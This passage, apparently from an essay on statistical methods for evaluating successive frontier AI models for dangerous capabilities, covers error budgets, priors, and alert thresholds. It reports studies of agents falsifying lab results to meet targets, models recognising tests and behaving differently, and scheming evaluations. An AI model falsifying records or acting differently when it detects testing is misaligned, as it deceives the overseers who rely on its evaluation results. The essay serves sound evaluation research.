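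When Zhang and colleagues used real data on handwritten digits, no update passed. The test had only 35 to 37 examples per digit and a tolerance of 3 percentage points. With a margin of error that holds for any distribution of scores, an update would have had to score about 38 points better than the old model to show that it was no more than 3 points worse. They therefore kept the old model every time, including in a second experiment where the updates were slightly more accurate on average. Their guarantee also covers only one attempt. A series of releases would need its own budget for errors and another for tolerated losses.

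*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) tests an error budget designed for an unlimited series of updates. The AI systems in the study analyse data to decide questions such as whether a generic drug is absorbed like the original or whether a new app feature increases purchases. An update can make such a system better at detecting real effects but also more likely to claim effects that don't exist. A validator therefore runs each update on newly simulated data with no real effect, and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on its false-claim rate is at most 4.52%. The permitted risk of mistakenly approving the r-th update shrinks in proportion to 1/r², which keeps the total risk over all updates at or below 0.5%.

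Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proposed ten updates in each of twenty runs. When the researchers accepted every update, false-claim rates reached 9.8% in the drug example and 18.3% in the app example. When they accepted only validated updates, the rates never exceeded 4.5% and 4.4%, and the systems kept 82% and 96% of the power of an idealised selection of valid updates. In one run, the model proposed checking the app data daily, which would have raised the false-claim rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this, the model proposed a stricter rule for launching early.

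Using fresh data also mattered. When updates were checked on the same fixed simulations, systems with false-claim rates above 5% passed in a fifth of the drug runs, though in none of the app runs. Sun and colleagues construct an extreme case in which an update behaves perfectly on the stored examples but always makes a false claim on new ones.

The study is good evidence that a shrinking budget needn't stop useful updates, but it covers only ten rounds per run. Sun and colleagues can also generate as much data with known answers as they like. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities usually has a limited supply of secure tasks and can't simulate a laboratory or a novice so easily.

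### Are later models treated unfairly?

Under the 1/r² budget, a developer's first model needs 34 clean trials and its twentieth needs 91. A safe model with a true rate of 1% has a 71% chance of a clean record on the first test but only 40% on the twentieth. Later models are usually more capable, which defenders can cite as a reason to test them harder, but the significance level depends on the number of tests, not on capability. A newcomer whose first model was just as capable as the established developer's twentieth would face the easier test.

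The 64% figure also overstates the usual risk, because only a dangerous model can be falsely cleared and the early models in a series may all be far below the threshold. If only the last three of twenty models are dangerous, testing each at the 5% level gives at most a 14% chance of clearing any of them. The 1/r² budget assigns 83% of the allowance to the first three tests, when there may be no dangerous model to clear. The evaluator could reserve more for later models, but would need a reason to expect danger there. That reason would probably come from a forecast of capability, which is close to the prior this approach was meant to avoid.

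The unfairness is reversed if the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, because a smaller share of the budget then makes it harder to raise an alarm. With the twentieth model's share, an alarm in a test with 29 trials takes eleven successes instead of seven. For a model with a true success rate of 20%, the chance of an alarm falls from 36% to 2%. An evaluator who is mainly worried about missing a dangerous model should therefore not give later models smaller shares in these tests.

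### Can developers afford it?

Each clean trial multiplies the chance of a false pass by 0.9, so the number of trials required grows only with the logarithm of the test's place in the sequence. The twentieth model needs about three times as many trials as it would without a budget, whether the threshold is 10% or 0.1%. Sun and colleagues prove a similar logarithmic result for their simulations.

Tripling the number of trials may be easy when they are automated, but it's a serious obstacle for a study with human participants. An experiment that needs 25 people in each group at the 5% significance level would need roughly 90 at the level allotted to the twentieth model to detect the same effect with the same power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) already says that, in practice, developers can't run dangerous-capability evaluations constantly.

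Makers of automated vehicles have a similar problem with even a single test. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, report that demonstrating safety statistically on the road often takes an impractical amount of driving, especially at higher levels of automation. They reviewed ways to reduce the amount and found substantial shortcomings in all of them. If a developer can't complete even one adequate test, dividing the error budget across releases increases the shortfall in testing.

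A developer could limit the number of trials by controlling errors over a moving window. Feng and colleagues let a manufacturer recover the allowance used by a test once that test leaves the window. With a window of 15 releases and a total of 5%, every model in the running example would need 55 clean trials, no matter how many releases came before it. But the guarantee would apply only within each window, so the chance of eventually clearing a dangerous model would keep growing.

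Another option is to control the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of cleared models that are dangerous. Zhou and colleagues suggest e-LOND, a method that does this with e-values as updates arrive in sequence. Each earlier model that passed increases the current model's share of the budget. If the first nineteen had all passed, the twentieth would need 77 clean trials with the 2% bet, compared with 112 under the 1/r² budget. An expected 5% share of dangerous models among those cleared is hard to accept when a false clearance could lead to mass casualties, though this kind of control may be reasonable when the result would only be a slightly worse product.

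Developers could also exploit the reward by releasing a series of harmless models to make the next test easier. Feng and colleagues recognised a similar problem, where a manufacturer could swap back and forth between two versions that were each acceptable as a replacement for the other, so they gave credit only for versions shown to be better than the previous benchmark. That rule would be wrong for dangerous capabilities, because a more capable model is more likely to be dangerous.

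Someone also has to decide which tests share a budget. A developer could start a new product line to get another 5%, or describe a large change as a minor update that needs no test. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A budget that covered only named releases would not have counted this change.

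Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies couldn't control errors indefinitely without sacrificing a lot of performance. They suggested that experts do a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy covering updates in between. A budget for AI models could restart after each review. The 5% would then cover a known number of tests, and the reviewers would have to consider what the earlier models' results implied about the next one.

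## Whether a predecessor's result carries over to its successor

Those reviewers would have to decide how much one model's result reveals about the next, a factual question that no statistical method can settle for them. An evaluator who shortens a test because the predecessor did badly on it has already answered that question, usually by assumption.

Statisticians call the assumption exchangeability. A set of quantities is exchangeable if swapping their labels would leave the evaluator's predictions unchanged. Giving the predecessor's trials full weight treats all the trials as exchangeable, so a success counts the same whichever model produced it. Partial pooling requires only that the models' success rates be exchangeable, which means the evaluator has no reason, before testing, to expect the new model's rate to be higher than the old one's.

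Hardly anyone believes this assumption holds for frontier models, since developers spend heavily to make each one more capable than the last. The evaluator can try to correct for this by modelling the difference between the old and new models. For example, the new model's odds of success might equal the old model's odds multiplied by some factor, with the factors for successive models treated as exchangeable.

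A developer has very few jumps to learn from. Five models with 200 trials each provide 1,000 trials but only four jumps. Even if those trials measured every success rate perfectly, the next jump would have a one in five chance of being the largest yet. To be 95% sure the next jump won't set a record, the evaluator needs 19 earlier jumps, and so 20 earlier models. Reynolds (2026) likewise argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that twenty outputs from one version of a model aren't twenty systems, and that related models on shared benchmarks aren't independent replications.

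### A simulated network attack

UK AISI has published the clearest series of results. Its test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

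The table shows one-sided exact tests of the three Anthropic results. The test in the last row calculates how often randomly shuffling the nine completed attacks among the thirty attempts would produce a rise at least as strong.

| Comparison | Completed attacks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and first Mythos version | 0 of 10, 3 of 10 | 0.11 |
| First and newer Mythos versions | 3 of 10, 6 of 10 | 0.18 |
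| Opus 4.6 and newer Mythos version | 0 of 10, 6 of 10 | 0.005 |
| Trend across all three | 0, 3 and 6 of 10 | 0.003 |

An evaluator who compares only the two Mythos versions finds no significant gain at the 5% level, but ten attempts per version were unlikely to reveal one. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 40 attempts per version.

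Neither increase between consecutive models is significant alone, but the overall rise across the three is. This is the best evidence here for looking at earlier models, because an evaluator who discarded each old result before testing the next model would have missed the rise. However, the trend test rejects only the hypothesis that all three success rates are equal, and much of the evidence against that hypothesis comes from Opus 4.6 scoring zero. The newer Mythos version might still be no better than the first. With a uniform prior on each rate, the probability that it is better is about 90%, and an evaluator who expects later versions to improve would put it higher.

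All thirty attempts also targeted the same network. AISI notes that its simulations lack active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off security alerts, so the series can't establish how any of these models would fare against a well-defended company.

### A failure to finish is weak reassurance

If an evaluator had used Opus 4.6's ten failures to predict Mythos Preview's results, starting from a uniform prior and giving the old record full weight, they would have put the chance of three or more completed attacks in ten at 9%, and of six or more at 0.4%. The mistake would have been partly to read too much into a small sample, since ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26% at the 5% level, and partly to assume that the new model had the same success rate as the old one.

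The average number of steps completed was a better warning than the number of completed attacks. If every step had the same chance of success and the attack ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a 95.3% chance of success at each step and a 22% chance of finishing. Raising the chance of success at each step to 97.6% would raise the average to 22 steps and the chance of finishing to 46%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump when evaluators count only completed attacks. Both models finished less often than this calculation predicts, presumably because some steps are much harder than others.

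A single obstacle can have a similar effect. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that capability can jump without a new model release, so a result may fail to carry over even between two versions with the same name.

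### What a steady trend can support

One argument for counting earlier results is that progress has been regular enough to forecast. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles an index of general capability that has risen fairly steadily since 2024. AISI tracks a narrower measure, the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

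If those trends hold, a predecessor just below a threshold is reason to suspect that its successor exceeds it. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at tasks that take an expert four hours, and its last model reached two hours. At AISI's rate, a model released five months later would probably be above the threshold, so the developer would have little basis for beginning with the assumption that it was safe.

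The trend is much less useful as a reason to relax. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which implies growth by a factor of about 1.7 in half a year. Three months later it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies a factor of 2.4. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could manage 16-minute tasks at 80% reliability. A doubling time of 4.7 months would have raised that to less than an hour by May 2026, but by then Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may have started below the trend, but not by enough to explain the gap. AISI says it can't yet tell whether the two new models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

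So although the February estimate changed little when AISI removed any one model, this didn't show how far the next model would depart from it. An evaluator can use such a trend to predict roughly how capable a successor will be, but to rule out that the successor has crossed a threshold, they need to know how large the rare big jumps can be.

Choosing a comparison model by its overall ability doesn't solve the problem either. UK AISI found that one open-weight model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. Any rule that exempts a model because it resembles one already tested would have to specify the test on which the two must perform similarly.

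### When old trial data can stand in for new

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which old results do carry over, and the conditions under which this works. It considers AI models that flag patients at high risk of a disease. In a trial, doctors give an intervention, such as an extra scan, to a random selection of the flagged patients and standard care to the rest.

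To test a new version of the model, the researchers run it on the patient records from the old trial. They can reuse the data from any patient whom both versions flag. They recruit new patients whom only the new version flags, and add more whom both versions flag if the old trial had too few.

This works because the model affects a patient only through the flag. If two versions raise the same flag for the same patient and the same treatment follows, the outcome shouldn't depend on which version raised it. Nercessian and colleagues state this as an exchangeability condition and turn it into a checklist that requires researchers to show that the patients, the definition of the outcome, the treatment and the doctors' compliance have not changed between trials.

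They also measured how much models agree on which 5% of patients are most at risk. In four pairs of models built to predict the same outcome, between 46.6% and 64.8% of the new model's high-risk group also appeared in the old model's. In two pairs where the old model predicted a different outcome, the overlap was 2.5% and 14.2%, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In simulated breast cancer studies, reusing data cut recruitment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million while keeping power at 80%.

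So even models with the same purpose disagreed on a third to a half of the patients they considered most at risk. Some of the pairs came from different developers, but the breast cancer pair came from a single team and had the lowest agreement of the four.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't simply copy this design, because the model's own answers are the outcome. To find out whether two models agree on a hazardous task, the evaluator has to run the new model on that task, which already produces the new result. The design would suit the control group in a study with human participants much better. In an experiment like OpenAI's, participants who had only the internet never used the model. A later study could reuse their scores if it recruited similar people, set the same tasks and graded them the same way, and if the internet hadn't become more helpful since.

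Reynolds draws nearly the same distinction for AI evaluation in general. He compares any two studies on five features: the system tested, the rule for choosing cases, the operating conditions, the outcome and the period. Anyone who wants to carry a result from one study to the other has to supply separate evidence that each difference is harmless, and a shared product name doesn't count as evidence. After an update, evaluators can often reuse task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures, but claims about what the model produces need new evidence if the model has changed materially. In his view, rapid turnover doesn't make evidence about an earlier model "applicable by default".

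Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview faced the same network attack task with the same definition of success, but the system and the date had changed. Reynolds would ask for evidence about how such changes affect success, ideally from several genuinely different models. A Bayesian could accept this and still object to ignoring, by default, a predecessor that succeeded in 2 of 20 trials. Ignoring it also requires the assumption that two successive models have nothing in common, which seems harder to believe than most priors.

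### Behaviour is less predictable than capability

Some measurements don't even change in a predictable direction. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, put AI agents in 40 scenarios where breaking a rule was a tempting way to meet a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but could find only 30, and it had permission to edit the laboratory results.

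The researchers tested nine models and their predecessors on the same scenarios. The share of runs with a serious violation fell in five successors and rose in four. Most changes were within sampling noise. The clear exceptions were rises from 40.0% to 62.8% for xAI's Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for OpenAI's GPT.

These are failures of behaviour rather than ability, since an agent that falsifies a record could have left it alone. The result therefore doesn't show that dangerous abilities rise and fall as erratically. But most capability tests also partly measure behaviour, because a model that refuses a task or makes little effort scores badly.

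The old results were still informative. Across the nine families, the correlation between the old and new violation rates was 0.79, and the average change was about 8 percentage points. An evaluator who knew only the predecessors' rates could have made a decent guess at which successors would behave worst, but could not have supported a claim about a threshold a few points away. The cautious Bayesian could shorten the test after a long clean record by assuming that success rates at most triple from one model to the next. That assumption would have been wrong here, because GPT's violation rate more than tripled.

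### Errors that every model in a series shares

Besides differences between models, a flaw shared by all the tests can mislead an evaluator. Suppose the evaluator's elicitation brings out only half of the successes a model is capable of. A model with a true success rate of 15%, well above the 10% threshold, then succeeds on 7.5% of trials. It passes the 29-trial test about 10% of the time, but it passes a 1,300-trial test with the same significance level more than 90% of the time. The larger test measures the wrong quantity more precisely, and adding a predecessor's results obtained with the same weak elicitation has much the same effect.

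A shared flaw would do less harm if it stayed constant, because comparisons between models would still be fair. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the flaw grows. The researchers measured how scores change with the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a model may use per attempt. Published evaluations often set a low limit. For one set of medical questions, it was usually about 16,000 tokens, while the researchers allowed 10 million.

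McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from three generations on five benchmarks and added existing data on cyber tasks, including The Last Ones. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several of the benchmarks, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A fixed low budget can therefore understate the new model's capabilities more than the old one's, making the jump between them look smaller than it is. They also describe their methods as deliberately simple, so even their high scores are lower bounds on what careful elicitation would find.

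Comparing two models requires testing both under the same conditions, but judging whether the new one is dangerous requires the best conditions available. AISI, for example, limits each attempt in its cyber time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates on its tasks are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. A developer that still has the old model can meet both requirements by running each model under both sets of conditions. If the predecessor's score exists only in an old report, it may be impossible to correct.

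Another shared error arises when models recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this from AI companies. Anthropic found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of the problems in a software benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Recognising a test can change what a model does, though it doesn't mean the model is holding back. One group of models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about whether they were being tested.

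Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that averaging more runs can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in settings that look like tests. One model might always show some behaviour in those settings and never elsewhere, while another shows it half the time everywhere. If an evaluator splits the runs evenly between the two kinds of setting, both models average 50%, however many runs there are. The evaluator has to compare the settings to tell the models apart. A series of clean results from models that all held back during tests would be no more reassuring than a single clean result, and if later models are better at recognising tests, the series could look safer as the models became more dangerous.

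Scoring rules matter as much. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 scored 50% when measured by steps and zero when measured by completed attacks. METR's estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete range from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on scoring choices. An evaluator who relies on a predecessor's result also relies on the scoring rule behind it. If that rule missed a dangerous ability in the old model, it will probably miss it in the new one.

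### Tests that fall behind the models

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of what happens when test development lags. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that tests can miss an ability but never detect one that the AI system lacks. The estimate of how dangerous a system is equals the highest level that any test detects, so it is a lower bound. If r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, then

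P(estimate ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from y up to the system's true level. The bias is the average estimate minus the true level, and it can't be positive.

Suppose the sensitivity is 2 at every level. The estimate is then half a unit too low on average, and the tests have an 86% chance of detecting that a system one unit above a threshold has crossed it. Now suppose evaluators have good tests only up to level 5, and the sensitivity is 0.5 beyond it. The average shortfall is still half a unit for a system at level 5, but it grows to 1.1 units at level 6 and 1.4 at level 7. The tests have only a 39% chance of detecting that a system at level 6 has crossed a threshold at level 5.

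This makes precise an asymmetry that the cautious Bayesian also faced. An evaluator can infer that a more capable successor has the abilities detected in its predecessor, but not that it lacks the ones that went undetected. If the estimates level off over several generations, the evaluator can't tell from them whether the systems or the tests have stopped improving.

The model leaves out a lot, including the fact that real dangers don't lie on one scale and that tests sometimes give false alarms. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the sensitivity will usually be difficult, and their results about lagging tests come from simulations. They recommend dividing investment between tests just beyond the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers, so that evaluators can follow progress without being surprised by a large jump.

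Evaluators also look for early warning from precursor tests, which measure simpler abilities that a dangerous one is supposed to require. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checked whether this had worked for scheming, in which a model deceives or subverts its developers or users to pursue a goal. Apollo had built precursor tests in May 2024 and more direct tests by that December. It ran 22 models 100 times on each test and found that the precursor scores predicted the direct ones weakly to moderately. The easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were uninformative or misleading, partly because they required one unexpected insight that even capable models missed. Apollo calls the analysis less rigorous than a full paper, and its direct tests did not separate the ability to scheme from the inclination to do so. Still, a predecessor's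 score of zero on a hard precursor test would have been poor evidence about its own ability to scheme, and even weaker evidence about its successor's.

AISI's cyber tasks show how quickly tests can become too easy to distinguish new models from their predecessors. The longest task takes an expert only 12 hours, and Mythos Preview has a perfect record on the long tasks. A successor that matched this record would appear equally capable, even if it were much better.

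## Which error costs more, and where to set the threshold

Two evaluators can agree on what an earlier model's record implies about a new model and still disagree about releasing it, because they differ on how much harm a mistaken release would do. Much of the argument about significance levels and priors is really about how bad each kind of error would be.

Suppose the evaluator has counted all the evidence and puts the probability that the model is dangerous at q. Let C_M be the cost of a miss, which means releasing a dangerous model without stronger safeguards, and C_F the cost of a false alarm, which means imposing those safeguards on a safe one. Releasing the model as it stands has an expected cost of q × C_M, and adding the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_F. The evaluator should therefore add them when

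q > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the cut-off is 1%. With a uniform prior, the model in the running example then needs 43 clean trials, compared with 28 at a 5% cut-off. Conversely, anyone who uses a 5% cut-off is treating a miss as 19 times worse than a false alarm.

| How many times worse a miss is | Cut-off | Clean trials, predecessor ignored | Clean trials, predecessor 0 in 20 | Clean trials, predecessor 2 in 20 |
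|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 19 | 5% | 28 | 8 | 40 |
| 99 | 1% | 43 | 23 | 60 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 65 | 45 | 87 |

The last two columns give the predecessor's record full weight. If that record is clean, this reduces the number of trials needed by 20. An evaluator who thinks a miss is 163 times worse than a false alarm would still want 28 trials, the same number as an evaluator who ignores the record and thinks a miss is 19 times worse.

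In Kaur's odds form of the rule, the cost ratio and the prior odds of danger matter only through their product. Two evaluators will therefore reach the same verdict from the same data if one thinks danger is ten times less likely but a miss ten times worse than the other does. When evaluators report only their verdicts, readers cannot tell whether they disagree about the model or about the stakes. Even if they agree on the ratio, applying it may take too many trials. With even prior odds and a miss 100 times worse than a false alarm, Kaur's formula requires 9,204 clean trials at a harm rate of 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Kaur considers the larger number out of reach of existing practice.

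The ratio also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer bears the losses from a delay itself, but most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. If the developer bears only a tenth of that harm, its own ratio is 9.9 rather than 99, and 22 clean trials would be enough instead of 43. That is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the ratio.

Assigning a fixed loss to each type of error is a simplification, since a model with an 11% success rate is hardly worse than one with 9%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm, including the ways harm could occur and the conditions of release. Suppose harm rises in proportion to the success rate, and safeguards become worthwhile at 10%. Then only the posterior mean matters, and with a uniform prior, 8 trials without a success bring it down to 10%.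 An evaluator who requires 28 or 43 such trials must think that harm rises steeply near the threshold, or that safeguards become worthwhile well below it (at a break-even rate of 1%, 98 trials are needed). The paper acknowledges important uncertainties in its numbers for cyberattacks and reports that, for biology, experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage are still missing.

### Choosing the significance level on purpose

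Neyman wrote in 1957 that the significance level should depend on circumstances that vary from one problem to the next (quoted in Lakens, 2019). *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018), which Mayo co-authored, recommends that researchers defend their level (alpha is its usual symbol) before collecting data, ideally by weighing costs and benefits.

Lakens and colleagues were responding to a proposal to lower the conventional significance level for new discoveries from 5% to 0.5%. One argument for the change was that if false hypotheses outnumber true ones ten to one, at least a third of significant results at the 5% level are false, compared with about 5% at the stricter level. Lakens and colleagues objected that such prior odds mean little until someone says which set of hypotheses they describe. An evaluator who estimates the prior probability of danger has the same problem,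 because the estimate could describe all frontier models, one developer's models, or only models whose predecessors had clean records. Mayo, in her blog post *Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2017), warned against endorsing a stricter level for reasons one doesn't accept.

The method for choosing a level is older than this dispute. As Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, recounts, Savage and the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, and several later groups arrived at the same idea independently. With danger as the null, the sum is

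π × C_M × α + (1 − π) × C_F × β,

where π is the prior probability of danger, α the chance of passing a dangerous model and β the chance of holding back a safe one.

The best significance level can be far from 5%. *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025) works through a study with 64 people in each group that looks for an effect of half a standard deviation. If type I and type II errors are equally bad and the hypotheses are equally likely, the best level is 10%. It falls to 3.3% if a type I error is four times as bad, and rises to 24.6% if the errors are equally bad but a real effect is four times as likely as no effect. Lakens and Maier also note that the usual combination of a 5% level and 80% power treats a type I error as four times as bad as a type II error. When the null hypothesis is that a model is safe, this convention treats a false alarm as four times as bad as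 missing a danger, which is the reverse of what most people worried about catastrophes believe. OpenAI has similarly remarked that a false negative may be the more harmful error.

Suppose an evaluator can run 46 trials to distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 1%. The best threshold depends on the prior odds of danger multiplied by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If this product is between about 0.7 and 7, the rule with the lowest expected loss allows at most one success, which gives a level of 4.8%. Between 7 and 80, it allows none, and the level is 0.8%. Above 80, no result from 46 trials would justify releasing the model. With even odds and a miss 99 times worse, the product is 99, so the evaluator needs a longer test. But if evidence from earlier models had lowered the odds of danger to one to twenty, the product would be about 5 and the ordinary 5% test would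 be right.

A Bayesian who uses the same two rates, odds and weights for the errors will pass the same results. Grieve gives the example of a planned trial of a drug for restless legs, in which a type I error counts three times as much as a type II error. The best frequentist level is 3.6% and the best Bayesian level is 3.1%, but both correspond to the same cut-off in the data. If the Bayesian instead fixes the type I error rate, the prior has no effect on the decision.

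The remaining disagreement is about when to use the prior. In a significance test, the evaluator uses it once, when designing the rule, and every pass then means the same thing. A Bayesian uses it again with the actual result. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) recommends reporting the strength of a rejection both before the data arrive, as the power divided by the significance level, and afterwards, as the Bayes factor.

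In the 46-trial test with one success allowed, power divided by the level is about 19. Starting from even odds, a model that passes therefore has a 5% chance of being dangerous. That chance is 1.2% if the model had no successes and 12% if it had one. Someone told only that the model passed should use 5%, but anyone who can see the number of successes should use the figure for that number. If the cut-off is 5%, they would then hold back a model that had one success, even though it passed.

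The Bayesian then applies the updated probability to the next model, after adjusting for how much models differ. The significance tester designs a new test and has to decide again how much the old results should affect its significance level.

### Who has to prove what

The choice of null hypothesis is a rougher way to account for how much harm each error would do, because it determines which of the two errors the significance level limits.

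People who want developers to prove safety usually argue first that a catastrophe could be permanent, while a delay postpones benefits. They add that outside auditors have less money, staff and access than the developer. In drug regulation, the company has to produce the evidence because it can best afford to, and regulators can keep a new drug off the market without proving it harmful. This argument about resources would hold even if the two errors were equally harmful, because the party that controls the testing should have a reason to do more of it.

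Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulation should halt development if tests show unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind the tests. These include the assumptions that a model which fails a substitute task would also fail the real one, and that evaluators brought out the model's full ability. They think developers might be able to justify both assumptions for misuse by people, but say it is unclear how anyone could do so for harm that a model causes by acting on its own.

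Opponents can reply that a null nobody can reject amounts to a ban, whatever the test results. The strength of this reply depends on why the null can't be rejected. The model may fail the test because it really is dangerous, in which case the test has worked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that once a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer can no longer justify release by arguing that it lacks the ability, and has to add safeguards. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher quoted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. Evaluators would then test the safeguards. The null would become "this model is dangerous even with its safeguards", which evaluators could reject if the safeguards were good enough.

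The objection is much stronger when the task has become too easy. If harmless models also succeed at it, no safe model can pass the test, and the result is weak evidence of danger.

Doubts about elicitation can also make the null impossible to reject. Suppose one dangerous model in fifty would show no sign of its ability in any number of trials, because the prompting was poor or the model held back. A clean record can then cut the odds of danger by a factor of fifty at most. If the odds start even, the probability of danger never falls below about 2%, so no number of trials can bring it under a 1% cut-off. When missing a dangerous model is much worse than flagging a safe one, reducing that one in fifty helps more than any number of extra trials.

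A needless restriction can do harm beyond the delay it causes. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) warns that an overly strict test may lose people's trust by the time a real danger appears, so a false alarm now could lead to a miss later. Putting the burden on developers still seems right to the extent that a miss is much worse than a false alarm and a safe model could pass the test. If no safe model could pass, a regulator who wants a ban should defend it as a ban rather than present it as the result of a measurement.

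### Why passing an easy test proves little

Righetti (2024), in the blog essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, argues that a model that fails existing tests is probably safe, but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. A model might answer difficult biology questions as well as doctoral students, yet be unable to fix an experiment that has gone wrong. If it learns to do that, critics can still say that a novice wouldn't know what to ask or how to carry out the advice. Developers make the tests harder each time models beat them, and may build a dangerous model before they have a test that would persuade people to take costly action.

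Righetti would start from a test that could persuade them. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, perhaps over three months, with $50,000 each and a secure laboratory set up like one in a garage. Half would have help from AI, and half would have only the internet. He recognises that people could still disagree about, for instance, whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough or whether it should be 50%.

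Suppose a model starts with a 5% probability of being dangerous and takes an easy test that every dangerous model and half of harmless ones pass. Failing would clear the model, but passing raises the probability only to 9.5%. Now suppose 80% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones pass a harder test. Passing this test raises the probability from 5% to 68%, and failing lowers it to about 1.1%.

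Whether 9.5% is enough depends on the response. For a minor safeguard such as extra monitoring, a miss might be 99 times worse than a false alarm, and the resulting cut-off of 1% would justify the safeguard before either test. Halting development needlessly does much more harm. If a miss is only twice as bad as a needless halt, the cut-off is 33%, and only the harder test can raise the probability that far. Harder tests therefore matter mainly for drastic responses, and a developer shouldn't use the lack of one as an excuse to delay minor safeguards.

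Few developers could run Righetti's experiment for every release. Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposes a similar test, a "limit eval", as a backstop in case capabilities advance quickly. The limit eval would also guide the design of cheaper tests, chosen so that a model that fails one would very probably fail the limit eval too.

### Setting the alert early

A developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed the capability threshold will usually act too late. It can set a lower alert threshold, but it needs to justify the size of the gap between the two.

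If success rates could double before the next test, the model's true rate today must be at most 5% to stay within the 10% capability threshold. If the elicitation might bring out only half of the successes the model is capable of, the rate under test conditions must be at most 2.5%. The test must also allow for sampling error. Showing at the 5% significance level that the rate is below 2.5% takes 119 trials with no successes, compared with 29 to show that it is below 10%.

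A model with a measured rate of 0.5% would set off this alert 45% of the time. With 250 trials and two successes allowed, the figure drops to 13%. The evaluator may also tolerate more false alarms here than at the capability threshold. If an alert leads only to fuller testing, a false alarm does little harm, so under the cost rule the evaluator would act at a lower probability of danger.

Multiplying worst cases can make a margin wider than intended. If growth and weak elicitation were independent and each had a one in ten chance of being as bad as assumed, both would be that bad only one time in a hundred. They may not be independent, because a low limit on computing per attempt tends to understate the capabilities of newer models most. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, and sometimes adding easier tasks to track progress. This would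 help an evaluator see how much of the margin remains.

A developer that tests more often needs a smaller margin for growth. Suppose the capability threshold is a cyber task that takes an expert four hours, and the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026. A developer that tests every six months would set the alert at about 1.7 hours, and one that tests every three months would set it at about 2.6 hours.

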